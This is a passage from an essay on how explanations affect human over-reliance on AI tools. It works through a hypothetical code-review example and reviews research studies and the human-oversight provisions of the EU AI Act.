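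The company should then compare the answers with what reviewers do. Suppose three reviewers start out thinking that 98% of both kinds of change are safe, and read 10% of each kind. A month after the new explanations arrive, the results are:

| Reviewer | Thinks safe: ordinary / permission changes | Reads: ordinary / permission changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 99% / 85% | 2% / 80% |
| Ben | 99% / 85% | 10% / 10% |
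| Carla | 98% / 98% | 2% / 80% |

Ana's trust and behaviour have both changed. Ben has learned where the tool fails, but something else, such as deadlines, determines what he reads, so a better explanation will not help him. Carla reads the right changes but has not changed her mind. Perhaps she is just following the message, in which case she may not know what to do with a new kind of change that has no message. Logs alone are not enough to tell her apart from Ana.

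Cabrera and colleagues asked participants for a single rating of their trust in the AI and found that the notes made no significant difference to that rating. If the notes lowered people's trust in the AI on woodpeckers and raised it on other birds, the overall rating could have stayed the same.

Hoffman and colleagues also suggest asking users to predict what the AI will do in typical and unusual cases, and to say how confident they are and why. This is a good way to test whether a reviewer knows the tool's limits. They suggest measuring how easily users can correct the machine, which would test directability. Less convincingly, they call willingness to adopt a system perhaps the "most powerful and direct" test. They admit that shallow explanations may satisfy many users, so a persuasive explanation could increase both adoption and over-reliance.

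Measurement can change behaviour, since a reviewer who has just rated the tool on permission changes may read the next permission change more carefully. To check for this, the company could ask only half of its reviewers for ratings and compare the logs of both halves. It would also need test cases with known flaws to find out how many each reviewer catches.

*Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* recommends using real tasks and representative users, and warns against convenient substitutes such as classifying birds. By that standard, the woodpecker result is promising but preliminary.

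### Little time, persuasion and unknown failures

Busy users may not read explanations. Cabrera and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw more of a model's workings were worse at detecting its errors because they had too much information. They recommend short notes that suggest an action and cover only common or serious failures, since people start to ignore constant alerts. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues add that people most need an explanation when something surprises them or gets in the way of a goal, so software need not always display one.

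Software should show a warning whenever a case belongs to a known group of failures, rather than wait for users to ask, because a failure like that of the *Royal Majesty*'s GPS gives them no reason to ask. In the code review example, the warning would appear on one change in ten.

Explanations may also persuade instead of inform, as they did in many of the experiments in the previous section. A warning about a failure is unlikely to persuade anyone to accept the answer it accompanies, but it may make answers without warnings look safe. In Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, that reassurance would have been justified because the AI was right on 95% of the items without notes, but it would not be justified if the list of failures were incomplete.

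Sun divides ways to reduce over-reliance into those that encourage users to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the AI is. Designers can combine the two. In a nutrition experiment described in *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users*, people who saw the AI's explanations without its recommendations made better decisions and learned more than people who saw the recommendations, with or without explanations. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests milder measures, such as a statement of the model's limits or an extra click before an important decision. These are easy to add, but people can get used to clicking through them.

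The most serious objection concerns general-purpose models, which do so many things that nobody can list all their failures. Developers cannot simply fix the failures they do find, because a fix for one problem may cause another elsewhere. But a company only needs to know how a model performs on the tasks it uses it for. If the model gets n randomly chosen cases of one kind right without a single error, its true error rate p could still be as high as:

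(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p ≈ 3/n

After 30 cases without an error, the model could still be wrong up to about 10% of the time, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 error-free cases. A small company can therefore rule out frequent failures but not rare ones. Its explanations should distinguish tasks on which the model has tested well from untested tasks.

Where a tool fails also changes when its model is updated. Suppose an update to the code review tool leaves one missed flaw in the 100 permission changes and 19 in the 900 ordinary ones. A reviewer who still follows the old explanation will find 0.8 flaws on average, half as many as by reading at random. To detect such a shift, the reviewer could use 20 of the 100 readings to check random ordinary changes. Over ten batches of 1,000, they would expect to find about one flaw in these checks if the tool's failures had not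 shifted, and three or four after the update.

### Users who cannot act on an explanation

An explanation can make users suspect an error, but they also need the skill to find the right answer and the authority to act on it:

Share of errors corrected = u × s × a

Here u is the share of the machine's errors that the user suspects, s is the share of suspected errors for which the user can find the right answer, and a is the share of those that the user is allowed to act on in time. Suppose an explanation raises u from 30% to 90%. If s is 80% and a is 90%, the share of errors corrected rises from 22% to 65%. If s is 20% and a is 10%, the share corrected rises from 0.6% to 1.8%.

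The Patriot crews were closer to the second case. A better explanation of the computer's classification might have made them more doubtful, but would not have given them the training or time to correct it. Likewise, a warning about the permission system is no use to a junior code reviewer who does not understand that system, or to an expert whose company automatically releases every change the tool passes. The warning may even do harm by letting the company blame the reviewer for an error they could not have prevented.

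### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in employment, education and migration. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text on human oversight. Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do so must be able to:

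- understand the system's capacities and limitations and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, here meaning over-reliance on its output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe stop.

These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in certain fields. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists these fields, which include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are covered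 only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Article 14 supports several of the design rules, especially explaining a machine's limitations and letting users redirect it. It mentions only over-reliance, but unjustified mistrust also needs correcting.

Awareness is also a weak remedy, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions did not prevent automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, add that the duty to enable awareness falls on providers, although some causes of the bias lie in the organisation that uses the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* partly fills this gap by requiring these organisations to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as support, but it does not mention automation bias. The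 2026 regulation also weakened a more general duty. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

Laux and Ruschemeier expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce, because for many decisions nobody can establish what an unbiased person would have decided. They want technical standards to refer to current research on automation bias. Such standards could require overseers to be tested on cases with known answers before a system goes into use. The tests should include cases the AI gets right, so that overseers cannot pass by rejecting everything.
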